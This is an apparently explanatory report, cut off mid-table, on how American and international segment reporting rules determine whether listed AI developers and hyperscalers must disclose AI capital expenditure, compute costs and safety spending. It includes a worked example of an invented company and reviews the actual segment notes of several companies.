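# Whether Segment Reporting Rules Could Expose Frontier AI Compute and Safety Spending

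## What segment reporting is and which AI companies must do it

Segment reporting is the practice of publishing separate financial results for each of a company's lines of business. Companies with listed shares must do it in the United States and most other large markets. The rules exist to show investors which parts of a company make money and which lose it. But anyone can read the results, and a regulator or researcher who follows AI might hope to use them to find out what the largest AI developers spend on computing power and safety, and what they earn by running their models.

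Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to go public. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) drew ten takeaways from them in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He gave figures for the cash Anthropic held ($131 billion) and the computing capacity it had committed to buy (roughly $800 billion), but his takeaway on safety had no figure. He criticized the company's tone, which he thought played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce that danger.

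### What outsiders want to measure

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on things that last for years, which for an AI company mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. The company deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation. If it pays $6 billion for chips and expects to use them for six years, it deducts $1 billion a year. It deducts operating expenses, such as salaries or electricity, in the period when it uses what it paid for.

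AI developers can buy chips, which is capital expenditure, or rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre, which is usually an operating expense. The companies that run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, and most of them have a big business renting out capacity. Anthropic rents heavily, and $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn its second-quarter profit into a third-quarter operating loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

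Regulators and researchers want to see AI capital expenditure because computing power is the easiest AI input to count, and companies pay for it early. A data centre that a company starts building this year affects how large a model it can train a year or two from now, so the spending gives some advance notice of future models. It also bears on other matters, such as how much electricity a region will need.

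Training is the computing a developer uses to build a model, and inference is the computing it uses to run the finished model for users. Customers pay for inference. If that income covers the cost of serving them and leaves enough to train the next model, the developer can continue without outside funding. Otherwise, it depends on investors or a richer parent company, and a regulator would like to know that before the funding stops. Commercial pressure also affects decisions about when a model is ready for release.

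Safety spending means the money, staff time and computing that a developer uses mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do. Figures on this spending would be useful largely for checking whether developers keep their promises. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got that share. Outsiders had no published figure to check this against, and OpenAI had no duty to publish one.

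### The filings and the segment note

A company whose shares are listed in the United States files its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and bonds. The SEC publishes them on EDGAR, its free online database.

The fullest regular filing is the annual report, Form 10-K. It contains the year's accounts, checked by an outside auditor, along with a description of the business, its risks and management's explanation of the results. After each of the first three quarters, the company files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, which does not need to be audited. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to 30 September has the usual layout. The balance sheet and other main statements come first, marked "unaudited" at the top, followed by 28 pages of notes and then management's discussion.

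Form S-1 is the registration statement that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Most of it is the prospectus, which investors read before deciding whether to buy. For researchers, the S-1 is often the best single source on a new company, because it covers several past years and SEC staff read drafts and send questions before any sale. That review does not guarantee that the numbers are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

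The segment note is one of the notes to the main financial statements, and all of these forms contain it where they contain accounts. The main statements combine all of a company's businesses. If a company makes $100 billion from advertising and loses $20 billion on AI, its income statement shows the same $80 billion profit as that of a company that makes $80 billion from advertising and breaks even on AI. The segment note reports revenue and a measure of profit or loss for each business separately, then reconciles them with the company total.

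For years, Amazon included its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, in a line for "other" sales. When it began to report the business as a segment in April 2015, investors learned that the business had made an operating profit of $265 million on sales of $1.57 billion in one quarter. Some analysts had assumed that it was losing money.

A company's segments follow the internal reports that go to its chief operating decision maker (CODM), usually the chief executive, rather than a fixed list of industries. The standards then set tests for which segments the company must report separately. A company may therefore have to publish results for AI if its CODM reviews AI as one business. If the CODM instead sees AI costs spread across search, advertising and cloud computing, the company has no AI segment to report, however much it spends on AI.

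The audit covers the segment note in a company's annual report. Many of the figures that circulate about AI companies are unaudited, especially run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a year by a method each company chooses. Listed companies also attach computer-readable tags to the figures in their accounts, so researchers can collect segment data from many companies without copying tables by hand.

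### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, writes the accounting standards, including the segment rules in Topic 280 of its rulebook. The SEC has the legal power to set accounting standards itself, but since 1973 it has left most of that work to the FASB and concentrated on enforcement. SEC staff review filings, write to companies with questions, and can bring a case against a company that breaks the rules. The SEC also sets disclosure rules for the parts of a 10-K outside the financial statements. Someone who wants AI companies to disclose a new figure could therefore ask either the FASB or the SEC to require it.

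Outside the United States, the main rule-maker is the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. More than 140 jurisdictions require most listed companies to use its International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Its segment standard, IFRS 8, issued in 2006, adopts the American approach almost entirely. Each country's regulator, not the IASB, enforces the standards, so two companies under identical rules can face very different degrees of scrutiny.

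### Which AI developers file

The largest American technology groups have filed financial reports for many years. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains its own models, as do Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Oracle is included because it rents data centre capacity to AI developers, though it does not compete with them at the frontier.

| Company | Filing status in December 2026 | Financial year ends |
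| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Files 10-K and 10-Q | 31 December |
| Amazon | Files 10-K and 10-Q | 31 December |
| Meta | Files 10-K and 10-Q | 31 December |
| Microsoft | Files 10-K and 10-Q | 30 June |
| Oracle | Files 10-K and 10-Q | 31 May |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed in June 2026; files 10-Q; first 10-K due in early 2027 | 31 December |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026; first 10-K due in early 2027 | 31 December |
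| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft with the SEC; listing planned for 2027 | No public accounts |

Because of the different fiscal year-ends in the last column, the annual capital expenditure figures in the hyperscalers' 10-Ks can't simply be added together. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ended in June and Oracle's in May. A researcher can rebuild a calendar year from Microsoft's quarters, which end in the same months as Alphabet's, but can only approximate one from Oracle's, which end a month earlier.

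SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is on the list because it owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May, gives its industry code as computer programming and data processing. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* that SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June after a sale that raised about $75 billion. The listing helped anyone who tracks AI spending, because SpaceX reports AI as a separate segment. In its September 10-Q, SpaceX said it was evaluating a combination with Tesla, the car company Musk also runs, and a merger of that size could lead it to redraw its segments.

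On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which allows the agency's staff to review a company's filing before its accounts become public. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results and, according to Rijo, put the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day as ANT. CBS News called the offering the largest IPO in history in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

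When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of about $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Two hyperscalers, Google and Microsoft, therefore own shares in a developer whose demand for computing helps fill data centres like theirs, which matters when reading any one company's accounts.

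SpaceX and Anthropic have not yet filed a 10-K. Both marked themselves as non-accelerated filers on their registration forms. A newly listed company has this status, whatever its size, until it has been reporting for a year. They therefore normally have 90 days after the end of the financial year to file a 10-K, while Alphabet and Amazon have 60. Their first audited segment notes in a 10-K should arrive by the end of March 2027.

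OpenAI is the large gap in coverage because it is still private. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential papers with the SEC, but added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved the listing to 2027 and was calling the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The plan to list still stood in December. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that a listing would bring "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*).

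Until then, outsiders have to rely on leaks and on what other companies disclose. A leak in early December put OpenAI's run-rate revenue at about $50 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company would not explain how it calculates the figure when asked. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has had to include a share of its losses in its own results, which reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. SEC staff may already have a draft segment note from OpenAI that the public cannot read. The public could get access only a few weeks before OpenAI's shares begin to trade, since Anthropic's accounts were public for 24 days before its shares began to trade and SpaceX's for 23.

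Chinese developers also divide into listed groups and private firms. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both New York and Hong Kong. As foreign companies they file an annual Form 20-F with the SEC and no 10-Q, although both publish quarterly results. Both use American accounting standards, so the FASB's segment rules apply to them. Tencent's main listing is in Hong Kong, and it reports under IFRS. Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups that mainly develop AI models, listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026, and the exchange there requires accounts twice a year. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were still private at that point, but several Chinese start-ups have had listing plans, and the exchange's register would show any new listings there. Outsiders have little information about the private firms beyond press reports and what the companies choose to publish. The best-known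 figure a private firm has published is DeepSeek's estimate of about $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments.

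## How the rules decide what a company must disclose

Topic 280, the American segment standard, applies to any company whose shares or bonds trade in a public market, or that files accounts to sell securities there. A private AI developer that sold bonds to the public would therefore have to report segments even if it never listed its shares. The standard relies on a company's internal reports, which accountants call the management approach. EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), a guide from one of the largest audit firms, reprints the main paragraphs of the standard and gives the firm's interpretation of them.

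An invented company with four units can show how the steps work. Advertising has revenue of $200 billion and a profit of $90 billion, cloud computing has revenue of $60 billion and a profit of $20 billion, and devices have revenue of $20 billion and a profit of $2 billion. The last unit is an AI laboratory, which has no revenue and loses $15 billion a year. (All later figures for this company are in billions of dollars.)

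### Which units are operating segments

The company first identifies its CODM, the person or group that allocates resources to the segments and judges their performance, whatever their job titles. EY describes a company whose president, chief executive and chief operating officer have equal votes on a committee that makes the operating decisions. That committee is the CODM, but if it only advised the chief executive, the chief executive would be the CODM. Every later step depends on this choice because the rules repeatedly refer to the information the CODM receives.

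A part of the company is an operating segment if it meets three conditions:

- It engages in business activities from which it may earn revenue and incur expenses.
- The CODM regularly reviews its operating results, to decide what resources to give it and to assess its performance.
- Separate financial information about it is available.

SEC staff generally treat a quarterly review as regular, and a less frequent one can also count. The separate information need not be a full income statement. Gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of what the unit sells) can be enough, and SEC staff said in 2015 that a company can't claim to lack separate information just because its units share some costs. Revenue alone usually isn't enough. If the chief executive of the invented company saw monthly subscription income from an AI assistant but not what it cost to run, the assistant would probably not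 be an operating segment. RSM's *Expanded Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2025), a guide from another audit firm, warns that a unit with only revenue reported may still qualify, since it may have hardly any expenses, or its managers may discuss their spending against budget with the CODM outside the regular reports.

A unit and its costs can also appear in the CODM's reports without the unit being a segment. In one of EY's examples, the CODM receives monthly figures for six product units in three divisions. The CODM makes decisions by division, and the company sets budgets and managers' bonuses the same way, so the three divisions are the segments. The company needs evidence for this conclusion, such as board papers, budgets and pay targets, and SEC staff may ask to see the CODM's reports. If the CODM relies on overlapping sets of results, one by product and one by region, and each has its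 own responsible managers, the company must base its segments on products.

The AI laboratory is hard to classify. Its lack of revenue does not by itself exclude it, because a start-up operation can be an operating segment before it earns anything, and so can a unit that sells only to other parts of the same company. But Topic 280 excludes a corporate headquarters, or a functional department that earns no revenue or only incidental revenue. EY thinks a division that only does research and development might qualify "in certain circumstances", if separate information about it exists and the CODM regularly reviews its results.

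The standard can therefore support either answer. A laboratory that sells access to its models, charges other units for them or expects to have customers soon looks like a start-up business, while one that shares its research across the company without charge looks more like a functional department. Many AI laboratories inside large companies do some of both, and the company decides how to classify them before any auditor or regulator reviews the decision.

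### Merging segments and testing their size

A company may choose to combine similar operating segments if doing so is consistent with the standard's purpose of helping investors understand the business. The segments must have similar economic characteristics and must also be similar in all of their products, production processes, types of customer, distribution methods and, where relevant, regulation. SEC staff have called these criteria a "high hurdle".

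"Similar economic characteristics" usually means similar long-term average gross margins. The standard sets no limit on the difference, but RSM reports that companies commonly start from a relative difference of 10%. Margins of 30% and 36% differ by 20% in relative terms, which is too much to count as similar without other evidence. The invented company's advertising unit keeps 45% of its revenue as profit and its cloud unit keeps 33%, a relative difference of about 35%. The company could not easily merge the two units even if their customers were the same.

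The company then tests the size of each segment that remains. It must report a segment separately if the segment meets any one of three thresholds:

- **Revenue:** its revenue, including sales to other segments, is at least 10% of the combined revenue of all operating segments.
- **Profit or loss:** its profit or loss, ignoring the sign, is at least 10% of whichever is larger, the combined profit of all the segments that did not make a loss or the combined loss of all those that did.
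- **Assets:** its assets are at least 10% of the combined assets of all operating segments.

Combined revenue at the invented company is 280, so the revenue threshold is 28. The profitable units earned a total of 112 and the only loss was 15, so the profit or loss threshold is 11.2, which is 10% of the larger figure.

| Unit | Revenue | Profit or loss | At least 28 of revenue? | Profit or loss of at least 11.2? | Reported separately? |
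| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | 200 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud | 60 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devices | 20 | 2 | No | No | No |
| AI laboratory | 0 | −15 | No | Yes | Yes, if it is an operating segment |

The laboratory fails the revenue test, but its loss is large enough to make it reportable. It might also pass the asset test if it owned a lot of chips. However, EY advises that a company need not apply the asset test if its chief operating decision maker receives no asset figures by segment.

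The profit or loss threshold rises with the profits of the rest of the company. If advertising had earned 140 instead of 90, the threshold would have been 16.2, and a laboratory with the same loss would have fallen below it. A company with a very profitable main business can therefore run a laboratory at a bigger loss without reporting it than a less profitable company can. Laboratories already in the accounts have a partial safeguard, because a company must keep reporting a segment it reported last year if management judges it to be of continuing significance. A company may also choose to report a segment that meets none of the thresholds.

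Internal prices can also change the result. If the laboratory charged the other units 15 a year to use its models, it would break even and its revenue of 15 would be below the threshold of 29.5, so it would fail both tests despite spending as much as before. American accounting standards have no explicit rule for pricing sales between segments. How often companies use the tests this way is a question for the research on avoidance.

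Finally, the reportable segments must together bring in at least 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers. If they don't, the company must add smaller segments until they do, with some freedom to choose which. EY gives the example of a company whose two large segments supply 67% of revenue. It could reach 75% by adding either a segment with 9% or one with 8%. In the invented company, advertising and cloud bring in 260 of 280, or 93%, so it can leave devices in an "all other" category. Because the test counts only revenue, it can never force a company to report a laboratory that has no sales.

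### What the company publishes for each segment

For each reportable segment, the company publishes the measure of profit or loss that its CODM uses. This measure does not have to follow the accounting rules for the main statements, so one company's segment profit may leave out depreciation while a rival's includes it. If the CODM uses several measures, the company must publish the one calculated most like the figures in the main statements, and may add others.

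Segment profit includes a shared cost only if the CODM's measure of profit includes it. A company that divides shared costs among segments must do so on a reasonable basis, but the standard prescribes no method. EY notes that dividing pension costs by number of employees could give quite different results from dividing them by total salaries. A company whose advertising, cloud and AI units share data centres faces the same choice on a much larger scale. It could divide the cost by hours of computing used or by revenue. Dividing by revenue would allocate nothing to the invented laboratory, which has no revenue, and an auditor ought to reject that result, but many methods between those two are defensible.

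Until recently, companies often disclosed little more than revenue and profit for each segment. FASB's *Segment Reporting (Topic 280)* (2023), an amendment known as ASU 2023-07, changed that for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2023. A company must now disclose each significant segment expense that it regularly provides to the CODM and includes in the segment's reported profit. The board chose not to limit the rule to expenses that the CODM regularly reviews, because companies might then disclose less. The rule also covers expenses that someone could easily compute from the CODM's reports. EY's *A closer look at the FASB's new segment disclosure requirements* (2024) gives the example of a segment with revenue of 100 and a gross margin of 60. The CODM never sees the cost of sales, but the other two figures show that it is 40, so the company must disclose it if it is significant.

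The rules set no percentage threshold for a "significant" expense. The company has to weigh both the size of the expense and its importance, and RSM reads the FASB's reasoning as barring companies from combining categories before making that judgment. In one FASB example, a company changes its internal reports so that the CODM begins to receive research and development expense by segment. If the amount is significant, the company must disclose it from then on and normally add it for the earlier periods shown. Safety spending would appear in a segment note in the same way if the CODM regularly received it as its own category and the company judged it significant.

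Whatever the company doesn't itemise goes into one remaining figure, called other segment items:

**Other segment items = segment revenue − significant segment expenses − segment profit**

If the invented company discloses staff pay of 22 as its cloud unit's only significant expense, other segment items are 60 − 22 − 20 = 18. The company must describe what the 18 contains, perhaps electricity, rented capacity and the depreciation of servers, but it need not give an amount for each.

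Depreciation is an exception, because an older rule covers it. A company must disclose a segment's depreciation if the segment's profit measure includes it, or if the CODM regularly receives the figure anyway. If the cloud unit's depreciation were 11, all of it within other segment items, a reader could work out that the rest of those items, including electricity and rent, came to 7.

Costs that belong to no segment appear as unallocated costs in the reconciliation with the company total. The laboratory's 15 appears there if the company treats the laboratory as a group research department. The following table shows the invented company's results under three ways of organising the same work, assuming it has no interest or headquarters costs.

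| | Laboratory is its own segment | Laboratory is a group department | CODM reviews laboratory as part of cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising profit | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cloud profit | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| AI laboratory loss | −15 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other (devices) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unallocated costs | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Company profit before tax | 97 | 97 | 97 |

The middle column would be harder to read in practice, because unallocated costs normally also include headquarters, legal and other central costs. Topic 280 requires a company to identify and describe each significant reconciling item separately, so an auditor or SEC staff member would have a reason to ask for the laboratory's cost on its own line. But the standard's own illustration, which EY adapts, shows unallocated corporate overhead of 250 on a single line with no breakdown, at a company with pre-tax income of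 590. The income statement would combine the laboratory's cost with the other units' research in total research and development.

The third column may be better for an outsider, even though the cloud unit's profit falls by three-quarters for no visible reason. The rule on significant expenses covers only expenses that count in a segment's profit, so it does not cover the laboratory's 15 when that is an unallocated group cost. When the 15 is charged to cloud and the CODM's report on cloud has a line for the laboratory, the company must publish that line if it is significant, and 15 out of total cloud costs of 55 very likely is.

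A company that only develops AI models may well have a single segment. Before ASU 2023-07, it was unclear how much of the standard applied to single-segment companies, and practice varied. They must now make all the segment disclosures. If the CODM manages such a company as a whole, SEC staff expect its segment profit to be net income, which the income statement already shows, so the new information comes from the expense disclosures. If the CODM regularly receives training costs and inference costs as separate lines, the company must disclose each one that is significant. If the company discloses no significant expenses, it must explain what expense information the CODM uses, such as budgets or forecasts.

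The amendment also extended nearly all of these segment disclosures to quarterly reports. Readers can't always check the expense figures against the main accounts, because the FASB decided not to require companies to reconcile them. Segment expenses may follow internal accounting methods, and a cost such as research can be categorized differently in different segments.

### When a company must give capital expenditure by segment

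Paragraph 280-10-50-25 contains the most important condition in Topic 280 for anyone tracking AI computing. A company must disclose a segment's total spending on additions to long-lived assets, such as buildings and chips, if the amount is included in the segment asset figure that the CODM reviews or if the CODM regularly receives it in some other way. Otherwise, the company need not disclose capital expenditure by segment, however large. If it provides no asset information for a segment, it must say so and explain why.

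The rule on significant expenses does not fill this gap, because capital expenditure affects segment profit only through depreciation. Suppose the invented laboratory buys chips for 30 on the first day of the year and expects to use them for six years. Its loss of 15 then includes 5 of depreciation on the chips. If the chief executive regularly receives capital expenditure by segment, the company must disclose the 30. Otherwise, readers may see only the 5 and must look for the purchase in the cash flow statement, which gives one total for the whole company.

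A chief executive who approves tens of billions of dollars for data centres presumably sees some breakdown of the money, but it may be by site, supplier or type of chip rather than by segment. A company that plans its data centres centrally and shares them among several units may have no figure by segment. To determine whether the paragraph applies, a regulator would need to see the CODM's regular reports, which are not public. The large AI companies' actual notes show how much the outcome varies.

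Even when a company reports figures by segment, it can charge the depreciation on its chips to one segment and count the chips in another segment's assets, or in no segment's. Topic 280 allows this if the company discloses the nature and effect of the mismatch. So the segment with the most assets may not be the one that uses the most computing.

### Figures for the company as a whole

Some disclosures do not depend on the CODM. Every company that Topic 280 covers, even one with a single segment, must also disclose certain facts about its products, geography and largest customers. It may omit the product or geographic figures only if providing them is impracticable, and it must then disclose that it is impracticable.

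A company must report revenue from outside customers for each product or service, or for each group of similar ones. The company chooses the groups. It could group subscriptions to an AI model with data storage and office software if it considered them similar, although SEC staff often question groupings that don't match what a company says about itself elsewhere.

A company must report revenue from its home country, from all foreign countries together, and from any single foreign country that is material on its own. It must report long-lived assets the same way. RSM suggests treating a country as material once it exceeds 10% of the total, or earlier if, for instance, its government might seize the assets. The asset figures can show that a company has moved a large share of its data centres and other property abroad, but they are year-end balances, not the amounts spent during the year.

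The customer rule has a fixed threshold of 10% of the company's revenue. If one customer accounts for at least that much, the company must disclose that fact, the amount and the segments that earn it, but it does not have to name the customer. A national government counts as one customer, as does a group of companies that the company knows to be under common control.

The threshold at the invented company is 28. If an AI developer rented 30 of cloud capacity, the company would have to disclose that an unnamed customer brought the cloud segment 30 in revenue. If the developer rented 27, the company would not have to disclose it, even though it supplied 45% of cloud revenue, because the test compares the customer with the whole company and not with the segment. Dependence on a single AI developer is therefore easier to see at a company that only rents out computing than at one that also has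 a huge advertising business.

### Why the rules follow internal reports

The United States first used fixed categories. According to FASB's *Background information and basis for conclusions*, a standard issued in 1976 required companies to report by industry and by geographic area. Companies had considerable discretion over what counted as an industry. In an FASB study of almost 7,000 public companies, cited by the business magazine CFO, about 75% said they operated in only one industry between 1985 and 1991. Investment analysts complained, and in 1997 the FASB replaced the old standard with Statement 131, which later became Topic 280.

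The FASB preferred the management approach because it would show investors the risks and opportunities that managers consider important and help investors better predict what those managers would do next. The segment note would also match the way the rest of the annual report describes the business, and the cost would be low because the company already had the figures. That last reason also explains the condition on capital expenditure. In general, the rule makes companies publish segment figures that management already uses and does not make them produce new ones.

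Because segments follow each company's own organisation, they can be hard to compare across companies. RSM points out that segments with similar names at different companies may contain different things. An "AI" segment at one company could include data centres that a rival reports under cloud. The company-wide figures on products and geography exist partly to make up for this, since all companies must report them however they organise themselves.

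Companies objected in 1997 that the new standard would help their competitors, and some have kept objecting. They worry that customers and suppliers will use segment profits in negotiations, and that private or foreign rivals will not have to publish the same information. The FASB refused to include an exemption for competitive harm because it feared that companies would overuse it. But it made concessions, which the Journal of Accountancy listed at the time. It dropped some proposed disclosures, added the 10% tests, let management choose the extra segments needed to reach 75% of revenue, and required figures on products and geography for the company as a whole instead of for each segment. Some of the gaps that now frustrate people who study AI spending come from these concessions. For example, a company need not disclose where each segment's data centres are.

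The IASB considered a softer exemption, under which a company could withhold information if it gave its reasons. It rejected the idea because it thought this would allow broad non-compliance, according to Better Regulation's *Lack of a competitive harm exemption*. It also thought that real harm was unlikely, because most competitors have other sources of detailed information about a company. That is probably less true of AI laboratories, whose training costs are closely guarded, than of most businesses the board had in mind. Some complained that listed companies would be worse off than unlisted ones, but the board replied that this was not a matter for it to consider. It would give the same answer to a listed AI developer that objected to publishing what a private rival can keep secret.

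Despite the refusal, companies still have a motive to disclose less. An official review found that Statement 131 broadly worked as intended, but Deloitte (2013) reported that the reviewers were concerned some companies might be merging segments to avoid competitive harm.

The invented company would have the same reportable segments under IFRS 8, which has the same 10% and 75% tests and the same condition for disclosing capital expenditure by segment. IFRS 8 replaced an international standard that, like the American one of 1976, made companies report by product and geography. It differs from Topic 280 in two ways that matter here. A company that uses IFRS must disclose a segment's liabilities if the CODM regularly receives them, which Topic 280 does not require. More importantly, the IASB has not followed the FASB in requiring companies to disclose significant segment expenses, as EY pointed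 out in 2024. Tencent, which uses IFRS, therefore has no general duty to itemise what each segment spends, while Alibaba, which uses American standards, does.

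## Finding AI capital expenditure in segment notes

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all report segments under Topic 280, so each must publish a segment's capital expenditure if its chief operating decision maker regularly receives the figure. Only Amazon and SpaceX publish such figures. SpaceX's is the closest to a direct measure of AI capital expenditure because the company runs AI as a separate business. For the other companies, researchers have to use less direct evidence, such as a charge for shared data centres or a total for the whole company.

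### Alphabet and Microsoft

Alphabet reported three segments for 2025: Google Services (search, YouTube, Android and the advertising on them), Google Cloud, and Other Bets, which includes its driverless taxis. Its chief operating decision maker (CODM) is its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who judges the segments on operating income. Alphabet says its segments "are not evaluated using asset information", and it discloses no assets or capital expenditure for any of them.

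Alphabet manages its data centres centrally and charges the segments for them, generally according to usage, headcount or revenue. The charge includes depreciation, so the cost of an AI chip eventually appears in Google Cloud's results, but in a line called "other costs and expenses" that also includes advertising and legal costs. In 2025 that line grew by 37% at Google Cloud, to $22.7 billion, and by 14% at Google Services. Data centres probably explain much of the difference, but Alphabet doesn't split the line or give depreciation by segment, presumably because it treats the charge as the price of an internal service. Alphabet also leaves part of the cost of developing its general AI models out of the segments' results.

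Alphabet spent about $91 billion on property and equipment across the whole company in 2025. Its finance chief has told investors that roughly 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking. This split does not show how much was spent on AI, because YouTube runs on servers too.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers the year to 30 June 2026 and splits the company's AI products across three segments. Azure, which rents out AI computing, is in Intelligent Cloud. The Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office software is in Productivity and Business Processes, while the consumer version is in More Personal Computing with Windows, Bing and Xbox. The CODM is the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft does not allocate assets to segments in its internal reports, and says it is "impracticable" to identify how much depreciation each segment's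 profit includes.

Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure and training benefits several segments, and the company generally divides the shared operating expenses in proportion to gross margin. In fiscal 2026, gross margins were $115.0 billion for Productivity and Business Processes, $79.9 billion for Intelligent Cloud and $30.6 billion for More Personal Computing. If Microsoft applied the method strictly, these segments would bear 51%, 35% and 14% of the shared AI costs, however much computing each had used. Running more servers for customers can even reduce a segment's share, because the higher direct costs lower its gross margin.

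Direct costs are a better guide. Intelligent Cloud's cost of revenue rose 95% in two years, from $29.6 billion to $57.9 billion, while its revenue grew 58%. Servers and the electricity to run them are the most likely reason, but the line has no breakdown.

Microsoft also publishes its long-lived assets, which rose by $103.6 billion in fiscal 2026 to $475.5 billion. Comparing this total with Alphabet's $261.8 billion at the end of 2025 doesn't show how much more Microsoft has in data centres, because the two companies count different assets. Alphabet counts only property, equipment and operating leases. Microsoft also includes goodwill (the premium it paid for companies it bought, such as LinkedIn and Activision Blizzard) and other intangible assets, which together made up about $142 billion of its total in June 2025. Microsoft's split between the United States and other countries is also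 an unreliable guide to where its data centres are, because it assigns assets to the country of the legal entity that controls them, so an American subsidiary's data centre in Sweden would count as American.

### Meta and Oracle

Meta reported two segments for 2025. Family of Apps contains Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and Reality Labs makes headsets and smart glasses. Meta's AI work falls chiefly within Family of Apps, so the accounts combine the data centres used to train its models with those used to select the posts and advertisements people see. Meta says its CODM, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, does not use asset information to evaluate the segments. The best available figure is therefore the company total, about $70 billion spent on property and equipment in 2025. This total overstates spending on frontier models by an unknown amount, which depends partly on what counts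 as a frontier model, since Meta's advertising systems are themselves AI.

Oracle's fiscal 2025 report listed three businesses: cloud and license, hardware, and services. It named the chief executive and the chief technology officer as its chief operating decision makers (CODMs). Oracle said it could not practically report assets by segment because it did not track them that way. In September 2025 it replaced its chief executive with two co-chief executives, which changed who served as CODM.

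The missing breakdown matters less at Oracle than at Meta. Oracle's consulting and hardware sales need little capital, so most of its capital expenditure must go to the cloud business. The total rose from about $7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $21 billion in fiscal 2025, and in December 2025 Oracle told investors to expect about $50 billion in fiscal 2026. Some of this pays for ordinary business computing, but treating nearly all of the increase as AI capacity would probably be close to right. The same assumption would be much riskier at Meta or Alphabet.

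### Amazon

Amazon has a cloud segment, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and two retail segments, North America and International. Amazon allocates property and equipment to all three, along with each year's additions and depreciation. It divides its technology infrastructure among them by usage, with most going to AWS. The additions, in billions of dollars, were:

| Segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
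| AWS | 24.8 | 53.3 | 96.5 |
| North America | 17.5 | 24.3 | 35.9 |
| International | 4.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Corporate | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 48.3 | 85.8 | 142.4 |

AWS accounted for 68% of Amazon's additions to property and equipment in 2025, up from 51% two years earlier. At the end of 2025, it accounted for $190.1 billion of the company's $357.0 billion of property and equipment. A company total would have obscured much of this shift, because additions in the North America segment, which includes retail and warehouses, also doubled.

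AWS's depreciation was $21.5 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of what Amazon added to the segment that year, so depreciation is a poor substitute for capital expenditure figures at companies that don't publish them. Depreciation does eventually reflect that spending, though, and the $8.1 billion rise in AWS's depreciation accounted for more than half of the rise in its operating expenses in 2025.

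The AWS segment includes storage, databases and ordinary computing as well as AI, and some of its customers are AI developers who use the capacity to build their own models. The AI portion can be roughly estimated by assuming that, without the AI boom, AWS would have kept adding property at the 2023 rate. Its additions in 2025 exceeded that rate by about $72 billion. AWS was already buying AI chips in 2023, which makes this estimate too low, but its other services would have grown anyway, which makes it too high.

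Amazon's AI spending could also exceed the AWS figure, because its retail businesses share the technology infrastructure and the servers they use count towards the North America and International segments. Amazon warns that this allocation can change from quarter to quarter with seasonal peaks and new products, so a busy shopping season could shift some spending from AWS to retail even if Amazon bought the same machines. The additions also include finance leases and property that Amazon has received but not yet paid for, so they will not match the purchases in its cash flow statement.

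### SpaceX's AI segment

SpaceX reports three segments: Space, which launches rockets, Connectivity, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, and AI. According to The Primer Desk (2026), an independent analysis of the company's filings for the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX names its chief executive, Elon Musk, as the CODM. In the S-1, SpaceX gave capital expenditure for each segment from 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. The investor Tunguz collected the same breakdown from its second-quarter results. In billions of dollars:

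| Period | Space | Connectivity | AI | AI share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 2024 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 50% |
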